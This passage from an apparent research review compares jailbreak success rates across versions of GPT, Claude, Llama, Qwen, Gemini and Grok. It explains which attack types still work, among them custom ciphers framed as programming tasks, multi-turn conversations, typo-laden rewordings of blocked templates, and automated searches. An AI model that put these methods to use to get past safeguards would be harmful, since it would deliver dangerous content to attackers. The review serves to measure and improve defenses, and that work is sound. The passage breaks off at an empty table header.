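| Many harmful examples in one prompt, 2024 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Permission to answer with a warning attached, 2024 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Attacks on the reasoning process, 2025 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

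The table offers little support for the tentative pattern Failure First see, in which older attacks work less well than newer ones. On DeepSeek-R1, the oldest and newest attacks did equally well. On Llama 3.2, the five newest prompts had two successes and the older ones had none, but if both types were equally effective, both successes would still fall among the five newest about 22% of the time. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

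The test is more informative about the judges that score responses. The researchers first used a keyword classifier, a common method in jailbreak research. It counted 20 of DeepSeek-R1's 25 responses as successful jailbreaks, but a closer reading found only nine. They also tested GPT-5.2 with all 64 prompts through OpenAI's coding tool. The classifier reported a 75% success rate, while a language model acting as judge found no successes.

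The classifier mislabeled responses because it relied on their style. Large models often explain a refusal at length or suggest safer alternatives, and the classifier labeled these detailed refusals as compliance. In one response, Llama 3.3 70B said several times that it would refuse but supplied the harmful content in between, and the classifier labeled this a refusal. A tester who used keywords to score both an old and a new model could therefore report a change in safety when only the style of the responses had changed.

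The corrected figures also have weaknesses. Claude labeled the responses from Llama 3.2, and Gemini labeled those from DeepSeek-R1 and the larger models, but the researchers had not measured how well the two models' labels matched human labels or each other. Their pages also give different counts of the DAN prompts, 17 on one and 15 on another.

### Simple encodings and custom ciphers

The same test helps show whether encoding attacks fail because the model refuses or because it can't read the text, which Chu and colleagues' results left open. The two small models usually couldn't read the text. In seven of ten cases, they invented a harmless message and presented it as the decoded text.

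GPT-5.2, by contrast, correctly decoded and then refused the harmful requests that Failure First gave it in Base64, in several simple ciphers, and in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's content filter blocked 10 of 12 encoded prompts before they reached the model, so the test provides little evidence about the model itself. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the well-known encodings no longer get past either company's safeguards.

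CodeChameleon works on a related principle and still succeeded 38.3% of the time on GPT-5.2. The prompt supplies its own decryption procedure and presents the request as a programming problem. Developers can't prepare for this by training a model on a short list of standard encodings, because an attacker can make up a new one. The programming task may matter as much as the encryption, since it gives the model something other than the request to work on. Huang and colleagues didn't test the two parts separately.

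*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another attack with made-up ciphers. The researchers reported it to the affected companies and noticed that by June 5, 2026, the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had begun giving shorter and less harmful responses. They found that the easiest way to prevent the attack was to make the model reason before answering. Claude Fable 5, released that month, no longer lets users switch reasoning off, so the researchers expect it and later Claude models to be mostly resistant.

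### Conversations over several messages

Attacks that develop over a conversation have remained more effective than most single prompts. In Unit 42's 2024 test, Crescendo, one such attack, succeeded in about 43% of attempts to get harmful content. It has no fixed text to block, and its first messages may be harmless.

Huang and colleagues' 1.7% success rate for Crescendo on GPT-5.2 may exaggerate the attack's decline, because they developed its prompts with other models. Tests in which the attacker responds to the target's replies have found much higher rates on other recent systems. Cisco (2026) compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 closed models from five companies and concluded that standard benchmarks understate the risk from repeated attempts. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, attacks in the study succeeded on Gemini 3 Pro about 18% of the time with one message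 and 73% with several. With several messages, the rate was 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast and between 11% and 16% for the Claude models.

The differences between providers are at least as large as those between old and new attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, tested models for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than 75% of requests in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or hacking. It found many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found none on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the test can't show whether the newer versions are safer.

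### Rises and falls between versions

Developers run their own jailbreak tests. OpenAI says on its evaluations page that it scores its models on two sets of jailbreaks, including StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT is public, so developers may have trained on it. Outside tests that apply the same procedure to successive model versions partly avoid this problem, at least when their prompts are new.

The table below shows two such tests. The Llama and GPT figures come from *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* and are for single attempts. The Claude figures come from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which counts an attack as successful if at least four of five judges find the response harmful. GCG and DSN automatically search for a string of characters that makes the model less likely to refuse.

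| Versions | Attack | Older version | Newer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 3 | DAN | 3.2% | 30.8% | Rise |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3 | Adaptive attack | 0.1% | 84.9% | Rise |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3 | DSN | 85.7% | 18.3% | Fall |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | DAN | 10.8% | 0% | Fall |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | GCG | 98.3% | 12.7% | Fall |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 | Persuasion in one message | 3.0% | 0.4% | Fall |
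| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 | Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | Fall |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | Persuasion in one message | 0.4% | 7.6% | Rise |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | Tree search | 5.0% | 8.8% | Rise |

The choice of attack can determine whether a newer model seems safer than an older one. Llama 3 appears much more resistant than Llama 2 when tested only with DSN, but much less resistant when tested only with the adaptive attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tested 30 published attacks using one standard procedure and found that success rates on a single model could range from 0% to 94%.

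On the Claude models, tree search was the strongest attack and fixed templates were the weakest. Persuasion barely worked on Fable 5, but it came within about a point of tree search on Fable 5.1, even though it uses only one message and no feedback from the model.

Cisco recommends that organizations publish success rates by type of attack for every model release, and deploy a model only if it has not become more vulnerable to the most effective types. An overall average would have hidden the rise in CodeChameleon's success rate on GPT-5.2, because the success rates of the other attacks fell by more.

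### Results by type of attack

In the table below, an attack is "mostly blocked" if it succeeded in at most 5% of cases on every 2025 or 2026 commercial model tested above, and "still working" if it succeeded in more than 30% of cases on at least one of them. All other attacks are "partly blocked", including those for which the main evidence comes from open models.

| Type of attack | Status | Evidence |
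|---|---|---|
| DAN-style personas | Mostly blocked | 0% on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (Huang and colleagues); 0.2% on Claude Sonnet 4, but 30.8% on the open model Llama 3 (*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*) |
| Examples of harmful answers | Mostly blocked | 0% to 1.7% on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (Huang and colleagues) |
| Standard encodings and rare languages | Mostly blocked | GPT-5.2 decoded the requests and refused them; a filter stopped most of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Failure First) |
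| Optimized strings of characters | Mostly blocked | 1.3% for GCG and 1.7% for DSN on Claude Sonnet 4, the only commercial model of 2025 tested (*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*) |
| Other role-play and stories | Partly blocked | 48.5% to 73.9% on products of November 2024 (Unit 42); 35.7% on open models (Maple and colleagues); 0% for nested fiction on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (Huang and colleagues) |
| Structured answer formats | Partly blocked | 32.8% on open models (Maple and colleagues) |
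| PAIR prompts developed on other models | Partly blocked | 18.3% on GPT-5.1 and 3.3% on GPT-5.2 (Huang and colleagues) |
| Persuasion in one message | Partly blocked | 0.4% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.6% on Claude Fable 5.1 (*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*) |
| Custom encryption inside a programming task | Still working | 53.3% on GPT-4.1 and 38.3% on GPT-5.2 (Huang and colleagues) |
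| Past-tense questions | Still working | 31.7% on GPT-4.1, 28.3% on GPT-5.1 and 13.3% on GPT-5.2 (Huang and colleagues) |
| Conversations over several messages | Still working | 73% on Gemini 3 Pro, but 11% to 16% on Claude models (Cisco, as reported by AlgeriaTech) |

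## Does rewording or regenerating a blocked jailbreak make it work again?

The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 blocked most of the jailbreak templates that Shen and colleagues tested. They then reworded the templates and ran them again on the same snapshot. On average, the most effective rewording method recovered about half of the success rate the templates had lost.

### Paraphrases and typing errors

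The researchers altered the templates by translating them into Chinese and back, by adding random typing errors, and by having the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 paraphrase them under two different instructions. When the model refused to paraphrase, which happened less than 1% of the time, they asked again until it complied.

The table shows results on the November snapshot. "Paraphrases needed" is the average number of paraphrases it took to beat the original wording's success rate.

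| Rewording | Average ASR | Paraphrases needed | ASR of the best template | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | | 47.7% | |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 34.4% | 8.8 | 60.0% | 3.3 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5, first instruction | 37.6% | 8.4 | 68.7% | 3.3 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5, second instruction | 35.9% | 8.8 | 71.4% | 1.6 |
| Typing errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 9.1 | 51.7% | 2.7 |
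| Typing errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 7.1 | 77.8% | 1.7 |
| Typing errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 9.6 | 85.7% | 3.0 |

The templates had averaged 67.1% on the June snapshot, so the update lowered their average by about 57 percentage points. Typing errors in 5% of words restored 28.5 of those points, and errors in 1% of words restored 16.6.

The average reworded template got answers to 38.8% of the questions, which was still no use to an attacker because the November snapshot answered 41.6% of the same questions when asked directly. Rewording had mostly removed the disadvantage of using a known template. But an attacker needs only one template that works, and the best one, with typing errors in 10% of its words, got answers to about twice as many questions as asking directly did.

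The typing errors are the clearest evidence that the safeguard depended on wording. They were in random words and left the template's purpose just as clear, so a model that refused because it understood that purpose should still have refused. The average ASR was lower when 10% of words had errors than when 5% did, perhaps because heavy misspelling garbled some of the instructions.

That possibility also makes the unrecovered half of the loss hard to interpret. The safeguard may have caught some of the reworded templates, or the rewording may have made them worse jailbreaks. Running the same reworded templates on the June snapshot, which had no such safeguard, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

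Shen and colleagues conclude that attackers typically need fewer than ten attempts to get around the safeguard. This overstates the result, because an attempt counted as successful if it beat the original template's attack success rate. For the 39 templates whose rate had fallen below 10%, a paraphrase could meet that standard and still fail nearly every time.

The counts also suggest that many paraphrases failed before one did better, so the success rates may describe selected paraphrases and not typical ones.

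### New prompts for each snapshot

An attacker whose prompt no longer works can also look for a new one. *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compared archived and newly generated prompts on the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5. The test used the same 390 questions as Shen and colleagues' study and paired each with 24 templates from their collection.

In Takemoto's method, the target model rewords a forbidden question and then receives the new version as a question. The program repeats this until the model answers or has received 25 versions.

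The archived templates succeeded on 77.2% of the questions in March, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The new prompts stayed above 80% on all three snapshots. Chu and colleagues later saw a similar contrast when OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 alias. Human-written jailbreaks became less effective, while GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP stayed fairly stable.

Takemoto's 51.3% is much higher than the 10.3% that Shen and colleagues measured on the same snapshot. Most of the difference probably comes from how the studies counted successes. Shen and colleagues averaged the success rates of individual templates, while Takemoto counted a question as jailbroken if any of its 24 templates worked. The two studies also used different judges.

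Results differ greatly between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. The table gives some of the results for the November snapshot. Every column, including the one for direct questions, allows 24 or 25 tries per question.

| Subject | Asked directly | Archived templates | PAIR | Takemoto's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0% | 6.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Illegal activity | 0% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 60.0% |
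| Physical harm | 3.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Financial advice | 63.3% | 96.7% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Health consultation | 43.3% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| All 13 subjects | 34.4% | 51.3% | 72.8% | 81.0% |

On the plainly harmful subjects, the old templates had almost stopped working, while both automated methods still succeeded on many of the questions. On financial and health advice, the old templates did better than either automated method. Much of their remaining 51.3% therefore came from questions that GPT-3.5 often answered anyway.

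Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, reproduce figures from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, that show the same gap. The AIM template never succeeded on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but PAIR succeeded in 71% of cases on GPT-3.5 and 34% on GPT-4.

### Why one curve fell and the other stayed flat

The falling curve in Takemoto's study shows how well a fixed set of public prompts kept working, while the flat curve shows whether a search aimed at the current model could still find a working prompt within 25 tries. A patch that recognized every archived template would lower the falling curve to the baseline but might not change the flat one.

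The flat curve doesn't show that the weakness behind the old templates still exists. Takemoto's method rewords the question itself and uses no persona, so a model could become immune to every persona prompt and still fail this test.

A steady success rate also doesn't show that the attacker's work stayed the same, because a search with a limit of 25 tries can succeed just as often while taking more tries. On the November snapshot, successful searches took 4.1 tries on average. The same average for the March and June snapshots would show whether the updates had made the search harder.

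Each snapshot also reworded the questions for its own test, so better rewording by a newer snapshot could have offset any improvement in its safeguards. Takemoto found that the success rate on the November snapshot of GPT-3.5 fell from 81.0% to 65.1% when Google's Gemini Pro did the rewording instead.

Huang and colleagues' PAIR prompts probably lost more of their effectiveness on GPT-5.2 because nobody had adapted them to that model. Takemoto's program, by contrast, kept trying prompts on GPT-3.5 until one worked.

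Repeated rewording can also change what a question asks. If the question becomes milder, the judge may accept a harmless answer as a success, which would inflate the success rate. Takemoto recognized this risk and restarted the search from the original question up to five times. On a second set of 50 plainly harmful requests, scored with a different method, the new prompts succeeded on 80% and the archived templates on 8%, so changes in meaning are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

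Takemoto also tested a simple defense called a self-reminder, which adds text to every prompt telling the model to answer responsibly. It cut the success rate of the archived templates from 51.3% to 35.9%, but the success rate of the new prompts fell only from 81.0% to 75.4%. Testing the defense only on archived jailbreaks would have made it look much stronger than it was.

### Old techniques on the models of 2026

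For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's researchers expected public jailbreak prompts to work poorly if copied word for word, because they assumed that developers block exact texts more thoroughly than the techniques behind them. So they wrote new versions using the same techniques. This gave them 67 building blocks, including a few they had invented.

They tested 1,000 random combinations of these blocks and 500 that an experienced tester put together. The table shows how many were universal jailbreaks, passing the 75% threshold in at least one of five dangerous fields.

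| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any model, and they mostly succeeded in the same fields where random search did best. FAR.AI concluded that expert guidance made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't uncover new kinds of weakness.

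The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. In a human-labeled sample, the automated judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes.

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. Expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. Whatever blocked the biological jailbreaks gave little or no protection in the other fields, even though the attacks used the same building blocks.

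Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 36 models with REPRO, an automated program that changes and combines prompts over many rounds, keeping the most successful. It can also reuse old attacks. It needs only a small open model as the attacker, running on one consumer graphics card. On a set of 50 harmful requests, it eventually succeeded with every request on every model, including Grok 2, Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4.1.

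This 100% can't show whether any version was safer than its predecessor, because the program searched until its judge accepted a response and the same judge produced the reported success rate. The number of prompts sent per search is more informative. Records survive for 211 searches on five models, with a median of 24 prompts and a maximum of 5,589. All 20 recorded searches on Grok 3 Mini took exactly 24 prompts, the size of the program's first batch. The 24 searches on a fast version of Grok 4.1 averaged 49.4 prompts.

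The rise from 24 to 49.4 is weak evidence that the newer Grok was harder to jailbreak. At least half of the searches on it also ended with the first batch, so a minority of long searches raised the average. The judge was also least reliable on this model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had two other models judge 33 of the newer Grok's responses, all three judges agreed on only 61% of them, compared with 97% of GPT-4o mini's responses to the same requests.

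Old attacks may account for some of these quick successes. REPRO stores prompts that have worked and can put up to eight of them into the first batch, so tests of later models could begin with attacks that had succeeded on earlier ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't repeat the Grok tests with an empty store, so their results don't show how often attacks carried over from one Grok version to the next, or how much the stored attacks had to change.

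### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, but more than 7 hours to find a new jailbreak for the second. Both tests covered only requests related to biological misuse, and both ended with a working jailbreak.

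Testers could reuse a public jailbreak in the first test but had to invent a new one in the second. This is the strongest evidence that safeguards have made it harder to replace a blocked jailbreak. AISI attributes the progress on some systems to additional safety training, real-time monitoring, and more work by developers to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

AISI compares two systems with different release dates, but doesn't name them or say that they belong to the same family, so they may not be versions of one model. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement, describes the increase as happening "between model generations", which could suggest that they are. The difference could come partly from one developer having invested more than another.

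Each system was also searched only once, and the time it takes to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of searching, the times for two equally secure systems would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. Pure luck is a less likely explanation here because the earlier jailbreak used a public weakness and the later one was new, but AISI's factor of 40 is not a precise measure of improvement.

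The extra effort is also needed only for some requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems in AISI's tests. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

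AISI's list of later blog posts shows no newer comparison of expert hours. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automating the search may reduce the hours of expert work a jailbreak requires, even if the safeguards stay the same.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* excludes this technique and every other method that adjusts its prompts to the target's responses, because such searches cost more. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that cheap, fixed combinations of known techniques don't work reliably on them, but a more expensive search might still succeed.

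### Narrow patches or higher costs

These results may mean that patches cover only the wording of known jailbreaks, or that they make attackers do more work. Both can be true of the same patch. Even a filter that recognized only exact texts would force attackers to reword their prompts, so the important question is how much work a patch adds.

The 2023 update to GPT-3.5 gave little protection against altered or repeated attempts. Adding random typing errors to prompts restored much of their lost success, and a program that made at most 25 tries per question succeeded as often after the update as before it. The update would have stopped someone who copied a prompt from a website and gave up when it failed, but it would hardly have slowed anyone who could run a short script.

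The narrow reading fits the best-defended models of 2026 less well. FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations were new texts, so a safeguard that only recognized old wording should have let many of them through, but none was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These models must resist the techniques themselves to some degree, or have other safeguards that don't depend on the prompt's wording.

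A filter that checks the model's response is one such safeguard, because a harmful answer remains harmful however the attacker phrased the request. The filter may still miss it, though. When Shen and colleagues applied OpenAI's moderation tool to GPT-3.5's responses, the success rate of the most effective prompt fell from 99.4% to 56.3%, but the average over all templates fell only from 68.5% to 59.4%.

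Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that these stronger defenses are not standard across the industry. A universal jailbreak costs $58 or $278, so an attacker can cheaply replace an old prompt that stops working. On open-weight models, the attacker may not need a new prompt. AISI points out that developers can't patch a model once people have downloaded it, so old prompts keep working on old copies.

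Even if an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, other attackers can skip that work if the expert publishes the prompt. They can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

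## Has an update ever reopened a hole that had been closed?

At least one old jailbreak seems to have started working again. Huang and colleagues tested 11 methods, including DRA, which conceals a request so that the model has to reassemble it. DRA succeeded on 22 of 60 questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one with GPT-4o and nine with GPT-4.1. Every model received the same prompts and the same judge scored the responses, so DRA fits the definition of a reopened attack, which works on one version, fails almost completely on a later one and then works again.

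GPT-4o probably refused most of the prompts rather than failing to follow them, since the weaker GPT-3.5 could follow them. Chance is harder to rule out. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were equally vulnerable to DRA, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 2% of the time, but with 11 methods to compare, the probability that at least one would show such a gap is up to one in five. The attack also soon stopped working again, with one success on GPT-5.1 and none on GPT-5.2.

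GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are separate models, so the DRA case doesn't show that a new snapshot of the same model can reopen a hole. In most of the other candidate cases, either the attack never stopped working or the testers changed something besides the model.

### GPT-3.5 from June 2023 to January 2024

Liu and colleagues ran GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP on ten dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They took their 160 questions and the instructions for their GPT-4 judge from Chu and colleagues. They ran each test three times and reported the average refusal rate. The success rates below are 100% minus that average.

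| Snapshot | Asked directly | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 28.7% | 85.6% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0% | 43.8% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 2.5% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 46.3% | 79.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.8% | 66.2% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 15.0% | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.3% |
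| GPT-4, April 2024 | 30.6% | 86.3% | 36.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 46.3% | 78.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 31.9% | 54.4% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 28.1% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 65.0% |

The November snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted all three attacks better than the June one. By January, GPT-3.5 had lost about three-quarters of that improvement against GPTFuzz and all of it against PAIR and TAP. The January snapshot still refused nearly every direct question, so a general increase in permissiveness doesn't explain why the attacks became more effective again.

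GPTFuzz recovered by 31 points, far more than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of less than 2 points on these two snapshots. The recoveries of PAIR and TAP are weaker evidence, at 13 and 10 points, or about 21 and 16 questions.

The hole narrowed in the November snapshot and widened again in the January one, but this doesn't meet the definition of a reopened attack, because none of the attacks had failed in November. GPTFuzz, for example, still succeeded on about 70 of the 160 questions that month.

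However, GPTFuzz may have produced much less harmful content on the November snapshot than 43.8% suggests, so the fix may have been more complete than it appears. The judge is instructed to accept any relevant content, even a statement that the model is willing to help. In Huang and colleagues' check, the same judge counted about four times as many successes as people did. People would need to label the original responses to settle this.

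The November snapshot was also bad at following instructions. On a simple test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, it scored 18.9%, compared with 87.4% for the June snapshot and 74.2% for the January one. Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the requested answer format. Some jailbreaks may have failed in November for the same reason. If so, they worked again in January partly because the model was better at following instructions again.

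### Old prompts or new ones?

Liu and colleagues don't explicitly say whether every snapshot received the same jailbreak prompts. Their overview describes a replay, in which other models, such as T5 and Mistral-7B, write the attacks and the researchers send them to each version. But they used T5 and Mistral-7B in their tests of misclassification and hallucination. In their description of the jailbreaks, a model uses the target's responses to improve the prompt, which would make these regenerated attacks.

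A comparison with Chu and colleagues' results also suggests that Liu and colleagues used new prompts for each model. Liu and colleagues measured a 57% success rate for PAIR on the chat version of Llama 2. With the same questions and judging instructions, Chu and colleagues got less than half that rate on the same model using PAIR prompts developed against Vicuna, so 57% would be surprising if Liu and colleagues had also used prompts developed against another model.

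If the prompts were new each time, the GPT-3.5 results show that the methods regained their effectiveness in January, but not whether a prompt that worked in June and failed in November would have worked again.

The paper also doesn't name the model that generated the PAIR and TAP prompts, or give the number of search steps. Liu and colleagues first posted the study in 2023, and the March 2026 journal version includes models that didn't exist when they began. If they used a stronger attacker model for the later additions, the newer models would look more vulnerable than they were. This matters less for comparing the GPT-3.5 snapshots, which came out within eight months of each other, than for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o.

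### Why human-written attacks seemed to decline

Chu and colleagues had found that human-written jailbreaks became less effective when the GPT-3.5 alias moved from the June snapshot to the January one. This does not necessarily conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that the January snapshot was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Liu and colleagues compared it with the November snapshot, which the alias had skipped, and they ran no human-written jailbreaks in their original form.

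Both studies ran the three automated attacks and found little change between June and January. In Liu and colleagues' results, PAIR and TAP changed by less than 2 points, and GPTFuzz fell by about 11.

The January snapshot therefore kept some protection against public prompts that the June snapshot had lacked, but it lost most of November's extra resistance to automated attacks. It may also have lost some of November's protection against public prompts. Running Shen and colleagues' 55 templates on the January snapshot would have directly tested whether any blocked prompts worked again.

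### GPT-4 and the April 2024 snapshot

GPT-4 became harder to jailbreak with each of its first three snapshots, and the third, from January 2024, resisted all three attacks best. The April snapshot then did worse against GPTFuzz than any of the earlier three. GPTFuzz's success rate rose from 46.3% to 86.3%, the largest reversal between two snapshots of one model in the study.

The April snapshot also answered twice as many direct questions as the January one. That increase of about 16 points could explain some, but not most, of the 40-point rise for GPTFuzz. GPTFuzz starts from human-written templates, so the April snapshot may have lost some protection against familiar persona prompts. Running the original templates would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues didn't do so.

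PAIR and TAP rose by only 5 and 7 points and remained below their June 2023 levels. TAP hardly worked as a jailbreak on GPT-4. On the June 2023 snapshot, it got answers to 37.5% of the questions, fewer than the 46.3% GPT-4 answered when asked directly.

GPT-4, like GPT-3.5, clearly regressed between two versions. But GPTFuzz succeeded on nearly half the questions even at its lowest point, so the hole had never been closed and the April snapshot didn't reopen it. Many users never received that snapshot because the alias gpt-4 still pointed to the June 2023 one. Developers who hadn't chosen a version therefore got neither the improvement nor the regression that followed.

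The move from GPT-4 to GPT-4o brought a larger change. PAIR's success rate rose from 36.6% on the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 to 89.4% on GPT-4o, released five weeks later, and TAP's rose from 28.1% to 78.7%. Each later snapshot of GPT-4o resisted the attacks better than the one before, but PAIR and TAP still succeeded more often on the last one than on any GPT-4 snapshot.

### Llama models with and without safety training

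The clearest apparent reopening in the study by Liu and colleagues was in Llama's base models, but these had only learned to predict text and had never learned to refuse. Liu and colleagues also tested the safety-tuned chat and instruct versions.

| Model | Type | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B | Base | 37.5% | 75.8% | 56.2% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Base | 17.5% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
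| Llama 3, 8B | Base | 38.7% | 65.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Safety-tuned | 23.8% | 56.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | Safety-tuned | 31.9% | 41.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama 1, 65B | Base | 25.6% | 78.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, 70B | Base | 41.9% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3, 70B | Base | 59.4% | 81.9% | 71.3% |
| Llama 2, 70B | Safety-tuned | 35.0% | 57.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3, 70B | Safety-tuned | 32.5% | 50.0% | 53.1% |

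On the small base models, PAIR's success rate falls from 75.8% to 11.2% with Llama 2, then rises to 65.0% with Llama 3. Meta can't have caused this by closing a hole in Llama 2's safeguards and reopening it in Llama 3, because base models have no safety training. TAP also succeeded five times as often on the safety-tuned Llama 2 7B as on the base version. The likely explanation is that a base model often continues the prompt instead of answering it, so the judge finds no answer and the study counts a refusal.

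Among the safety-tuned models, however, success rates fell from Llama 2 to Llama 3 in four of six comparisons. They rose by 8 points for GPTFuzz on the small models and by 10 points for TAP on the large ones, increases small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the Llama 3 models did much worse in all the tasks therefore doesn't hold for jailbreaks on safety-tuned models. They also write that the base version of Llama 3 70B had the highest refusal rates among models of its size, but their table shows it had the lowest.

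These results cover only two safety-tuned generations, so they can't show a hole being closed and then reopened. The same is true of the adaptive attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Its success rate jumped between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which is a severe regression, but there was no earlier version on which the attack had worked. The 13B results can't show a reopening either, because Liu and colleagues had no Llama 3 model of that size.

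The refusal rates for direct questions are another weak point. Liu and colleagues found that the safety-tuned Llama 2 7B answered none of the 160 questions when asked directly, but Chu and colleagues got answers to 31% of the same questions from the same model. Any measure that divides by the direct refusal rate, such as the performance drop rate, therefore depends on which of these results it uses.

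### Qwen models that were never hard to jailbreak

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. The Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 models were all tuned. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the Qwen 3 models were base or tuned.

| Model | Asked directly | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 7B | 75.0% | 88.1% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 2, 7B | 68.8% | 86.3% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
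| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 60.0% | 78.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 9.4% | 86.3% | 81.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 36.9% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 30.6% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 13.7% | 89.4% | 84.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen 1.5, 72B | 78.1% | 91.2% | 65.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 2, 72B | 31.2% | 83.1% | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 8.1% | 76.2% | 85.1% | 79.4% |

Every attack succeeded at least 64% of the time on every version, so there was no closed hole to reopen. Newer models refused far more direct questions, but the attacks worked about as often as before. On the largest models, PAIR and TAP became more effective. PAIR was counterproductive on Qwen 1.5 72B, which answered more questions when asked directly. The Qwen 2.5 version refused 92% of questions when asked directly but answered 85% under PAIR.

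Further safety training could have closed much of the gap. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B on about 20,000 safety examples, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 83.1% to 13.7% and TAP's from 84.4% to 9.4%, though GPTFuzz's fell only to 56.2%.

### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

The figures quoted earlier from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* belong to a larger study by Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The larger study contains the best recent candidate for a reopened hole, an attack that became much less effective on Fable 5 and then more effective than ever on Fable 5.1.

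Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests. In the persuasion attack, an attacker model reframes each request once, for example by appealing to authority, without feedback from the target. The static attacks apply a fixed transformation, such as an encoding or DAN-style role-play.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
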